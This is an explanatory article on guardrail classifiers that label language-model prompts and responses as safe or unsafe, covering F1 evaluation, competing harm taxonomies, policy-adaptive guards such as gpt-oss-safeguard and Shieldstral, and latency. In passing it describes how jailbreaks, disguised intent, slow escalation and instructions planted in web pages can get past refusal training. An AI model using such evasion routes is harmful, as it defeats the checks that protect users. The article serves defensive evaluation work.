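# Guardrail classifiers for language model outputs: design, F1 evaluation and open release

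## What is a guardrail classifier, and how is its accuracy counted?

A guardrail classifier, or guard, is a model used only to label text going into or coming out of a language model as safe or unsafe. The language model takes a user's message (the prompt) and produces a response. The guard reads the prompt, the response or both, and returns a label, sometimes with the kind of harm involved. A written policy defines which content counts as unsafe, and its list of harm categories is called the taxonomy.

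Companies put guards into AI products because language models sometimes write harmful text even when their developers train them carefully. Many guards are free to download, and developers mostly compare them by F1 score, a single figure calculated from counts of right and wrong labels.

### Where a guard sits

A diagram in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* shows the usual arrangement. The user's prompt goes through an input guard to the language model, and the model's response goes through an output guard before reaching the user. Some products screen only the prompt or only the response, and a single guard can score both in one call.

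The two positions have different costs. An input guard that blocks a prompt saves the expense of generating an answer, and its check can run alongside the main model's work. An output guard needs something to read, so the application may have to hold text back until the verdict arrives. (Some guards shorten the wait by scoring the response while the model is still writing it.)

An output guard usually reads the prompt too, but only as context for labelling the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of a response that begins "Sure, here is the recipe", which could be fine or terrible depending on what the user asked for. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, illustrate how a prompt and its response can get different labels. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo,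 which falls under criminal planning.

### How this differs from teaching the model to refuse

The more familiar defence, refusal training, is built into the language model. Developers teach the model to answer acceptable requests in full and to decline the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the model learns to judge what the user seems to want, so users can get around the training by hiding their intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a dry technical question about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

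OpenAI's remedy was to train on the answer instead. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues used a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is. This is closer to an output guard, but it applies only during training, and nothing outside the model checks what it writes afterwards.

A guard adds an outside check without changing the language model. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) described the trade-off in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, before the current guards existed. Developers can improve a separate safety layer on its own and attach it to any chatbot. But the layer takes extra computing power and makes a model harder to share. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave the layer off, whereas safety that developers have "baked in" to the model is harder to remove.

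In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. They sent 2,000 harmful jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play) and 250 harmless prompts in the same style to Tulu-2, an open chatbot.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts the chatbot complied with | Harmless prompts it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 alone | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Tulu-2 with the WildGuard guard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
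| Tulu-2 with extra safety training | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Both | 0.7% | 1.7% |

So the guard did about as well as the safety training, and the combination did better than either, but with a few more needless refusals. There are reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. WildGuard screened both prompts and responses here, so the 2.4% does not measure an output guard alone. MD-Judge, a guard that checked only for harm in the response, lowered the figure to 25.7%. The test also counted any compliance as a successful attack, even if the answer was harmless, which puts a guard that judges answers at a disadvantage. And the jailbreaks came from the same generation method as much of WildGuard's training data, which presumably improved its result.

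In practice, large developers use both methods. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a policy of "defense in depth," in which the company trains its models to respond safely and also runs separate classifiers over inputs and outputs.

### Why screen the response if the prompt has already passed?

Because a prompt and its response can deserve opposite labels, and this happens in both directions.

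A harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues describe a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer gives a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A conversation can also escalate so slowly that no single message looks harmful, or the model can pick up an instruction planted in a web page it reads for the user. An input guard that checks only the user's request finds nothing harmful to flag in these cases.

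Conversely, a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt by refusing. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *SafeTune* (2026) tested four small models on the same 137 harm-seeking prompts, three times each. Qwen 3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 102 of the prompts, Gemma 3 1B to 74, Llama 3.2 1B to 10 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 8. Because the models received identical prompts, no label on the prompts could have distinguished these outcomes.

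WildGuardTest, the test set that Rao and colleagues built for their guard, also contains more harmful prompts (754) than harmful responses (about 282), out of roughly 1,700 of each. The researchers deliberately paired prompts with refusals as well as compliant answers, so these figures don't estimate the ratio in real traffic.

A response can be safe without being a refusal. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but Lenin and colleagues would count an answer as safe if it explained how investigators examine fires. A response that begins with a refusal can still be harmful, for example if the model politely declines and then gives the procedure anyway. Rao and colleagues use the question "How to kill a Python process?", where Python is a programming language. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss killing are both safe, so WildGuard uses a separate label for refusals to distinguish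 them.

How strict to be with prompts therefore depends partly on what comes after them. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba found that guards and test sets disagreed more over prompts than over responses. The team suspects that test-makers differ in philosophy. Some follow a "trust-but-verify" approach and let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will respond well. Others prefer to "prevent-at-source" and block a risky prompt even if the answer might have been harmless. The trust-but-verify approach needs an output guard to check the responses. Some developers now build matching input and output guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input guard, and HaloGuard 2.0 applies the same policy to responses.

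### From a score to a flag

Language models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word. Most guards are small language models, or parts of one, and they compute the probability that the text is unsafe. In Llama Guard, for instance, this is the probability that the first token of its output will be "unsafe".

The threshold is the score above which the guard flags a response. For example, the guard flags a response that scores 0.62 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones. This tradeoff is unavoidable unless the guard's scores separate the two groups perfectly.

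A flag is only a signal, and the application decides what to do with it. Lenin and colleagues list the main options:

- stop the response where it is
- replace the rest of it with something safe
- let it finish and send it to review.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of replacement, a stock apology and an abrupt change of subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower classifier in the background, so the user gets an answer without delay and the company can still step in afterwards. A mistaken flag does more harm if it cuts off a user's answer than if it goes to a reviewer and wastes a little of their time.

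### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers test a guard by running it on responses that already have trusted labels, usually from human annotators, and comparing its outputs with those labels. By convention "positive" means harmful, as in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), so a true positive is a harmful response the guard flags. A false positive is a safe response it flags, a false negative is a harmful response it lets through, and a true negative is a safe response it lets through.

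Suppose a test set has 100 responses, of which 20 are harmful. The guard flags 22 responses, and 16 of those are harmful. It therefore flags 6 harmless responses by mistake, misses 4 harmful ones, and correctly passes the remaining 74.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Safe response | 6 false positives (FP) | 74 true negatives (TN) | 80 |
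| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are harmful | TP/(TP+FP) | 16/22 = 72.7% |
| Recall | share of harmful responses that the guard flags | TP/(TP+FN) | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | share of safe responses that the guard flags | FP/(FP+TN) | 6/80 = 7.5% |
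| False negative rate | share of harmful responses that the guard misses | FN/(TP+FN) | 4/20 = 20% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 32/42 = 76.2% |
| Accuracy | share of all responses that the guard labels correctly | (TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN) | 90/100 = 90% |

The false negative rate is 100% minus recall. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. According to *TRACE* (2026), a guard with a high false positive rate blocks a lot of safe content, and one with a high false negative rate lets unsafe content reach people.

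Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. In the example, the same six mistakes make up 27.3% of the flags but only 7.5% of the safe responses. A reviewer working through the flags would find that 27.3% of them are wrong, while the chance that an ordinary user has a safe response flagged is closer to 7.5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/precision and 1/recall. That average is half of (TP+FP)/TP + (TP+FN)/TP, or (2TP+FP+FN)/(2TP), and inverting it gives the formula in the table. With a harmonic mean, perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. A guard that flagged all 100 responses would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, which gives an F1 of 33.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%.

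F1 excludes true negatives, which here are the 74 safe responses that the guard correctly let through. They are left out because they would outweigh the other counts when most responses are safe. A guard that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 80% on this test set, but an F1 of zero.

But because F1 leaves out the safe responses a guard correctly passes, it measures false alarms against the number of harmful responses caught, not against the amount of safe content that got through. If 900 more safe responses were added to the test and the guard correctly passed them all, the false positive rate would drop from 7.5% to 0.6%, but F1 would stay at 76.2%. *TRACE* describes a high F1 as a sign that a guard blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass, which slightly overstates what F1 shows. F1 also changes with prevalence, the share of responses that are harmful, even if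 the guard's error rates stay the same. Some researchers report a fuller set of numbers. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which introduces a guard called LR-Guard, reports precision, recall, F1 and both error rates, though for prompts and not responses.

### From word lists to Llama Guard and after

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. Xu and colleagues noted that a listed word may be inoffensive in context, and that a model can write something offensive using only unlisted words. Toxicity classifiers came next. The best known, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for insults, threats and similar content.

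By 2020, chatbot researchers were running classifiers on both user messages and chatbot replies. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a second line of defense in Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a classifier that replaced unsafe responses with canned ones.

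Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues complained that existing moderation tools did not distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, were available only as online services and relied on small models. As far as they knew, they were the first to treat prompts and responses as separate classification tasks.

WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis-Guard followed in 2024. Guards from 2025 and 2026 include Llama Guard 4, NemoGuard, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, OmniGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, Shieldstral, LR-Guard and the two HaloGuards. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces another and compares it with still others, including PolicyGuard, DynaGuard and AgentDoG. Perspective API's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for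 a standalone tool of its kind.

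## What counts as a harmful response, and who sets the rule?

An F1 score depends on which responses someone has decided are harmful. For most guards, the company that trains the guard makes this decision. It writes a policy, labels examples according to it, and trains the guard on them. The published policies agree on the worst content, such as help with violent crime or encouragement of suicide, but differ a good deal on the rest.

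### Three taxonomies

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines the 14 categories of Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, says the categories follow the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and add one for attacks on code interpreters. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains how the consortium chose the hazards for an early version of its list. A hazard qualified if the harm from the model's response was widely recognised as illegal, or if it posed heightened risks to society or to individuals. The list was not meant to be complete.

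NVIDIA's list is longer. *AEGIS* (2024) started with the categories that OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Llama Guard had in common, then added Profanity and Threat from Perspective. It also separated sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, which the original Llama Guard did not do. *Aegis2.0* (2025) has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones, some of which came from harms that annotators had described in their own words. These, plus "Needs Caution" and "Other", are the 23 categories in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*.

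Qwen3Guard has nine categories, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and one of them applies only to prompts.

| | Llama Guard 4 | NVIDIA | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 14 | 23 | 9 |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Specialized Advice | Unauthorized Advice | No category |
| Swearing | No category | Profanity | "Offensive language", under Unethical Acts |
| False political claims | Only about how elections work | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy | Politically Sensitive Topics |
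| Unclear cases | No label | Needs Caution | Controversial |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about cholesterol, and the chatbot recommends two grams of plant sterols a day. Llama Guard 4's policy prohibits "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", so this response is unsafe. NVIDIA's policy probably gives the same result, because *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) uses a question about cholesterol supplements as an example of a prompt that is unsafe by default. Qwen3Guard has no category for advice, so the response is safe under its policy unless the dose is dangerous.

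These labels come from reading the definitions, which a trained guard may not apply so literally. But the definitions do conflict, and it is hard to say that any of the three companies is wrong. A bank would probably not want its chatbot to recommend supplements, while a pharmacy might have built one to do that.

### Why the response gets its own label

Policies also need different rules for prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard's policy covers prompts that raise harmful topics or try to draw out an unsafe answer, but it covers responses only if they deliver harmful information or advice. Its Jailbreak category applies only to prompts, because the answer to a jailbreak is judged by its content.

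In two examples from NVIDIA, a user uploads a photograph and asks, "How can I steal money from here?" In the first, the assistant declines to help plan a theft, and the expected labels are unsafe for the prompt and safe for the response. In the second, the assistant describes a robbery involving a fake ID and a lock picked with an old lady's cane. Here both expected labels are unsafe, with the categories Illegal Activity and Fraud/Deception, and the response would still be unsafe if it had begun with a refusal.

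Like WildGuard, Qwen3Guard reports refusals separately from harm. Its 4-billion-parameter version found 98.4% of the refusals in WildGuardTest, but about one in six of the responses it labeled as refusals were not refusals.

An experiment by the Qwen team shows that a chatbot can respond safely to harmful prompts without refusing most of them. The team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward for training a small chatbot, then tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. When the reward depended only on Qwen3Guard's safety label, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the trained chatbot refused only 5.3% of the time, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of its responses as safe.

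That last figure depends on the judge. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model that the team used as a second judge, rated only 86.5% of the same chatbot's responses safe. Some of the gap may come from errors by either judge, but the two may also have applied different rules.

### Test sets follow different rules too

The people who build test sets have their own policies on what counts as harmful, and a guard loses points whenever its policy differs from theirs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this most clearly with two sets of prompts, one from NVIDIA's Aegis project and one that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation classifier. WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4% on the Aegis prompts and 72.1% on OpenAI's, while Google's ShieldGemma-9B had 70.3% and 82.1%. If one guard were simply better, it should have scored higher on both. The Qwen team's explanation is that OpenAI's set has a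 more permissive policy, under which WildGuard flags too much.

The Qwen3Guard team built a test of 4,038 Chinese responses on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard-4B scored 90.3% when it treated borderline cases as unsafe. WildGuard scored 17.7%, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 26.3%, even though NVIDIA's taxonomy also has a political category. Language explains only part of the gap, because the same two guards scored 75.4% and 72.9% on Chinese translations of BeaverTails, a more general set of responses. The company that wrote Qwen3Guard's policy also wrote the political test, so the result mostly measures agreement with that company about which political statements are harmful.

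### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard addresses these disagreements with a third label, "controversial", for content that different applications might reasonably treat differently. "Unsafe" covers content that is harmful in most settings, and "safe" covers content that is fine in most settings. The deployer counts controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

NVIDIA had tried something similar. *AEGIS* introduced Needs Caution so that annotators would not have to call an ambiguous text unsafe, and left it to the system's designer whether to block such texts. (The prompt in NVIDIA's documentation nevertheless lists Needs Caution among the unsafe categories.)

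Human annotators applied NVIDIA's label. The Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, so it produced the label from disagreements between models:

1. The team split its training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained two models, one strict and one loose, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples. The ratio affects how readily a model flags borderline text.
3. The models trained on one half then labelled the other half.
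4. Where the strict and loose models disagreed, the example became "controversial".

Afterwards the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help clean up the labels.

This is a clever way to find borderline cases, but two models can also disagree because a text is badly written or about something rare in the training data, even though people might easily agree on it. The label is therefore a reasonable proxy for differences between people's policies, but the team does not report checking it against actual disagreement between people.

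The team also trained the 4B guard without the label, for comparison. These are F1 scores in percent:

| Test set | Text labelled | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | Prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | Prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| WildGuardTest | Responses | 76.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
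| XSTest | Responses | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| HarmBench | Responses | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |

On ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to an open chatbot, loose mode raised the score from 71.1% to 80.9%. On Aegis, strict mode raised it from 86.1% to 90.9%. These gains are better evidence of a policy difference than the comparison between guards, because the guard is the same and only how one label is read changes.

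Both of those are prompt sets, though. On the seven response sets that the team tried, the two modes were never more than 6.8 points apart, compared with 15.6 points on Aegis prompts. On HarmBench, the guard did slightly better without the label in either mode. The third label therefore seems much more useful for an input guard than for an output guard. (A deployer also has to know which mode suits its own policy, and on a test set one can simply pick the better score afterwards.)

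Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes change what counts as harmful within its nine categories, but they can't add a new category. A bank that wants to block advice about supplements can't do so by switching modes.

### Guards that read the policy

A policy-adaptive guard takes the policy as part of its input, so the deployer can change the rule by editing text. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy. It learns what unsafe examples have in common from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test image guards under a single policy, so they don't find out how the guards would perform under another.

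The distinction between fixed and adaptive guards is not entirely clear. Llama Guard 4 reads its category list in the prompt, and Meta invites developers to edit the descriptions. But a guard may not follow an edited policy. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), who built the SingGuard guard at Ant Group, argue in their report *SingGuard* that ordinary training teaches a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels, which the guard may keep using whatever the prompt contains. Three recent guards try to avoid this in different ways.

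#### gpt-oss-safeguard: a written policy and reasoning

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before classifying the text under that policy. The policy can cover more than safety in the usual sense. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

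The design comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts who had the policy in front of them. The company recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when the developer has few labelled examples and can tolerate some delay.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models, which lack the policy training, scored about 32%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

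These numbers make the guards look worse than they are, because a mistake on any one policy fails the whole text. A guard that got each of five policies right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time. Still, a developer enforcing many rules in one call should expect the guard to get some of them wrong fairly often.

The written reasoning helps developers see why the model flagged a text and revise the policy, but it is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including statements that do not match the policy the model was given.

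#### Shieldstral: a yes/no question

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters, and outputs no reasoning. *Introducing Shieldstral* argues for adaptive policies with the example of content that can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform.

Each request has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and level of strictness, a query consisting of one yes/no question (such as "Does this content promote physical violence?"), and a document containing the text to judge. The document can be a response alone or with its prompt.

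As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in their report *Shieldstral*, the guard looks only at the model's logits for "yes" and "no". Logits are the raw scores a language model gives to each possible next token. If these are z_yes and z_no, the guard's score is:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, the score is 0.5, and if the "yes" logit is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73. The default threshold is 0.5, and the calculation takes a single pass through the model.

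It is difficult to make a small model's answer depend on the question. If every harmful text in training came with a question whose answer was "yes", the model could learn to detect harm without using the question. Calvi and colleagues therefore used contrastive pairs, in which the same text appears with two questions that have different answers. For example, a message encouraging someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep gets a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for a neighbouring category.

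Some pairs came from existing public datasets. For another 4.4 million of the 54.1 million examples, a language model rewrote a harmless text to violate one category but not its neighbour, and wrote a question about each category. These categories came from a training taxonomy with 73 narrow categories in 11 groups.

To test adaptability, the researchers designed a second taxonomy by hand, with 12 groups, 26 subgroups and 52 narrow categories. Most of the groups have a rough counterpart in the training taxonomy, but no narrow category matches exactly. For instance, the test taxonomy divides sexual content by consent rather than by how explicit it is, as the training taxonomy does. The researchers also reversed the training arrangement by pairing one question with two texts. If the question is about deliberate physical harm, the guard should answer "yes" for a text describing an assault and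 "no" for one describing a kidnapping, although both are harmful.

Shieldstral's F1 on this test was 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times as large and wrote long reasoning for each answer. Guards with fixed taxonomies did far worse, as expected, because they weren't trained to answer such questions. In the physical harm group, WildGuard scored 47.0% and Qwen3Guard-8B 62.6%, compared with 90.0% for Shieldstral.

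One reason for caution is that Mistral designed the test and generated its texts by much the same method as Shieldstral's training data. This presumably favours Shieldstral, although the two sets of texts came from different language models. Averages also hide some odd results. On the subgroup for attacks on groups of people, gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 65.0%, although it did well on the narrower categories of hate speech and discrimination within that subgroup. Shieldstral scored 93.9% on the same subgroup.

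The researchers also measured what each stage of training contributed, using a separate validation set. Training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, which they take as a sign that the guard could already handle unfamiliar policies. This seems generous, because always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 77%. The correct answer was "yes" for roughly 62% of the set, since the model answered "no" to everything before safety training and was right 37.8% of the time. Training on the generated pairs raised Shieldstral's F1 to 84.4%, above the always-"yes" baseline.

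Adding the new categories lowered F1 on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data slightly, from 88.5% to 87.1%. The researchers reversed most of this drop by blending the weights of several versions of the model. The blend scored 88.0% on Aegis 2.0 and 88.7% on the new categories.

#### SingGuard: one rule at a time

SingGuard, from June 2026, handles images as well as text. It takes a list of rules and reports whether the content is unsafe and which rule it broke. In slow mode, it goes through the rules in order, marking each as hit, not hit or not applicable. In fast mode, it gives the answer directly. A hybrid mode gives a quick verdict first and continues to the reasoning only if the model's confidence is low.

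Bai and colleagues trained the guard on the same content under different policies to keep it from relying on the shortcut described earlier. They narrowed a rule, added an exemption or wrote a new prohibition, then relabeled the content to match. Their test has 2,000 such examples, split equally among four cases. The guard averaged 74.2% accuracy in slow mode, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. The results do not separate prompts from responses.

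| Default policy | Policy supplied | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard improved on the general model only in the two cases where the right answer was "unsafe". When the supplied policy allowed the content, it did slightly worse. It also still missed 43% of the content that only a new rule prohibited, which is a concern for a company that wants to add its own rule and rely on it.

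### Fixed or adaptive?

The main argument for an adaptive guard is that a company can enforce a rule that appears in no published taxonomy without collecting labelled examples and training its own classifier. The company can also change the rule the same day. OpenAI, for example, often starts with strict policies when it launches a model and relaxes them as it learns the real risks.

An advantage of a fixed guard is that two companies using the same version and settings enforce the same rule, and a published F1 score describes the guard they are running. With an adaptive guard, the score depends on both the guard and the policy it was tested with, so it may not hold for a policy the company has written.

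OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. So a company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may do better to train a classifier to apply that policy.

Speed is a weaker objection than it used to be. Reasoning is slow, and SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per example in slow mode, compared with 0.43 in fast mode. But its hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds and lost less than half a point of accuracy on the changed policies, and Shieldstral doesn't use reasoning at all. Reasoning also doesn't always help. When NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on custom policies, reasoning raised the score for a game development policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film production policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

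Someone still has to write the policy, and that work is easy to underestimate. A company that borrows Llama Guard's rule on medical advice must decide whether "drink plenty of water" counts as specialized advice when the user has a fever. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that vague, incomplete or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts. SingGuard may also label a harmful response safe if no active rule covers it, so a company that writes three rules about banking and forgets self-harm could end up with less protection than under the default policy. It is safer to keep a general policy in force and add to it.

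Shieldstral has a practical version of the same problem because it can check a response against only one question at a time. A company that wants to know which of 14 rules a response broke has to ask 14 questions, or ask one broad question and not find out which rules were broken.

Companies can also combine the two kinds of guard. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers that are meant to miss very little, and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner, which applies the detailed policy. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

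## What kind of model reads the response?

Most guards are language models that researchers have retrained to label text. How a guard produces the label can affect the user's wait more than the size of the model does. Nearly all the timings below come from guard developers using different hardware, so they are comparable only within one test.

### Guards that write a label

Most language models are decoders, which read text from left to right and write their answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the whole model. A generative guard writes its verdict the same way.

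Llama Guard established a design in 2023 that later classifiers followed. It is a retrained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its input contains the conversation, a taxonomy of six categories, and instructions that specify whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's, so one model can do both jobs. It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the relevant categories.

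WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released the following year, is about the same size. It reads the prompt and response together and writes three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. This is convenient, but the answers come without a score, and because the model generates text, it can also produce unusable output. Mozilla's software for running WildGuard treats a response as unsafe if it can't find the verdict in WildGuard's output.

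Both guards now serve mainly as baselines. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports average F1 scores across five sets of responses of 60.0% for Llama Guard, 71.2% for Llama Guard 3 and 81.0% for WildGuard. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, and other newer guards include Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. Newer guards don't always score higher. In a comparison on four response sets in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 84.1%, WildGuard 82.4% and Llama Guard 4 70.8%.

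Most of the delay comes from writing the verdict rather than reading the text. Zaratiana and colleagues ran several guards on one Nvidia A100 chip, one text at a time. Qwen3Guard-8B took 426 milliseconds (ms) for a text of 64 tokens and 486 ms for one of 1,024 tokens, so sixteen times as much text added only 60 ms. The 4B version (4 billion parameters) was hardly faster, at 421 and 454 ms.

### Guards that read a score

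A guard can save time by outputting a single token. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text as input and outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the text breaks the policy. The probability of "Yes" is the score, as in Shieldstral. In the same test, ShieldGemma's 27B version took 85 ms on a 64-token text, about a fifth of Qwen3Guard-4B's time. Much of this advantage disappears on longer texts because a large model processes input slowly, and at 1,024 tokens ShieldGemma took 314 ms.

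ShieldGemma 27B has an average F1 of only 66.5% in the GLiGuard comparison, but this is weak evidence against reading a score. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *GuardReasoner* that ShieldGemma targets only four kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), while the test sets cover many more.

A score is useful mainly because the deployer can move the threshold. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard that compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as its first token, with preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They argue that Qwen3Guard can't offer this because its output starts with the fixed word "Safety:" rather than the verdict. This seems too strong, since the verdict always follows that word and anyone running the model could read the probabilities there with a little more work.

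The first token that Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard generates gives a category as well as a verdict (Lin, Liu and colleagues, *YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). Each of the guard's 28 harm categories has a short code that counts as one token, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons, and safe text has its own code. The first token's probability is the score, and a deployer can set a different threshold for each category. If someone wants to know why the guard flagged a response, the model can go on to write an explanation.

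The published rule can miss harmful responses because it compares only the most likely category with its threshold, which the developers set at 0.8 for responses. Suppose a response about bomb attacks gets 0.45 for dangerous weapons and 0.45 for terrorism. The guard gives it at most a 0.1 probability of being safe, but the response is allowed because neither category reaches 0.8. Comparing the total probability of all the harmful categories with the threshold would avoid this.

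### Encoder guards

An encoder does not write anything. It reads the whole text at once, so its representation of each word can draw on what comes after as well as before, and a small classifier turns the result into scores. GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs released in May 2026, has only 0.3 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. The input begins with a schema, which names each task (such as response safety) and lists its possible labels. The text to judge comes after the schema.
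2. The encoder reads the schema and the text together in one pass, so its representation of each label depends on the text.
3. A small network converts each label's representation into a score.
4. For safe or unsafe, the higher score wins. For the 14 kinds of harm, every label that scores at least 0.5 counts.

One pass can therefore give a verdict, the kinds of harm and whether the response is a refusal. Shieldstral would need a separate question for each.

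GLiGuard also combines these answers. If it detects any kind of harm, the verdict becomes unsafe, even if the main label was safe. This made no difference to the average F1 on responses, because a 2.1-point gain on HarmBench cancelled out small losses on the other three sets. A detected refusal changes the verdict to safe, which is more worrying because it could let through a harmful response that opens with a refusal.

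#### How much faster?

Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard took 26 ms for 64 tokens, 16.6 times as fast as Qwen3Guard-8B, and 73 ms for 1,024 tokens, 6.6 times as fast. But they ran Qwen3Guard with a basic software library that companies would be unlikely to use for a busy service.

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) used vLLM, a program designed to run language models efficiently. With this setup, Qwen3Guard-8B took 91 ms at 1,024 tokens, about three times as long as GLiGuard's 29 ms. When the guards handled many texts at once, Qwen3Guard processed 65 a second and GLiGuard processed 43.

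That result may overstate Qwen3Guard's speed on long texts. The model took only 3 ms longer for 1,024 tokens than for 64, compared with 60 ms longer in the GLiGuard test. The smaller increase may be because this test repeated the same text and vLLM reused earlier work, which would rarely happen with real responses. Stepanov and Smechov did not record the hardware or settings, so this is hard to check. An encoder's true speed advantage on long texts is probably between the two estimates.

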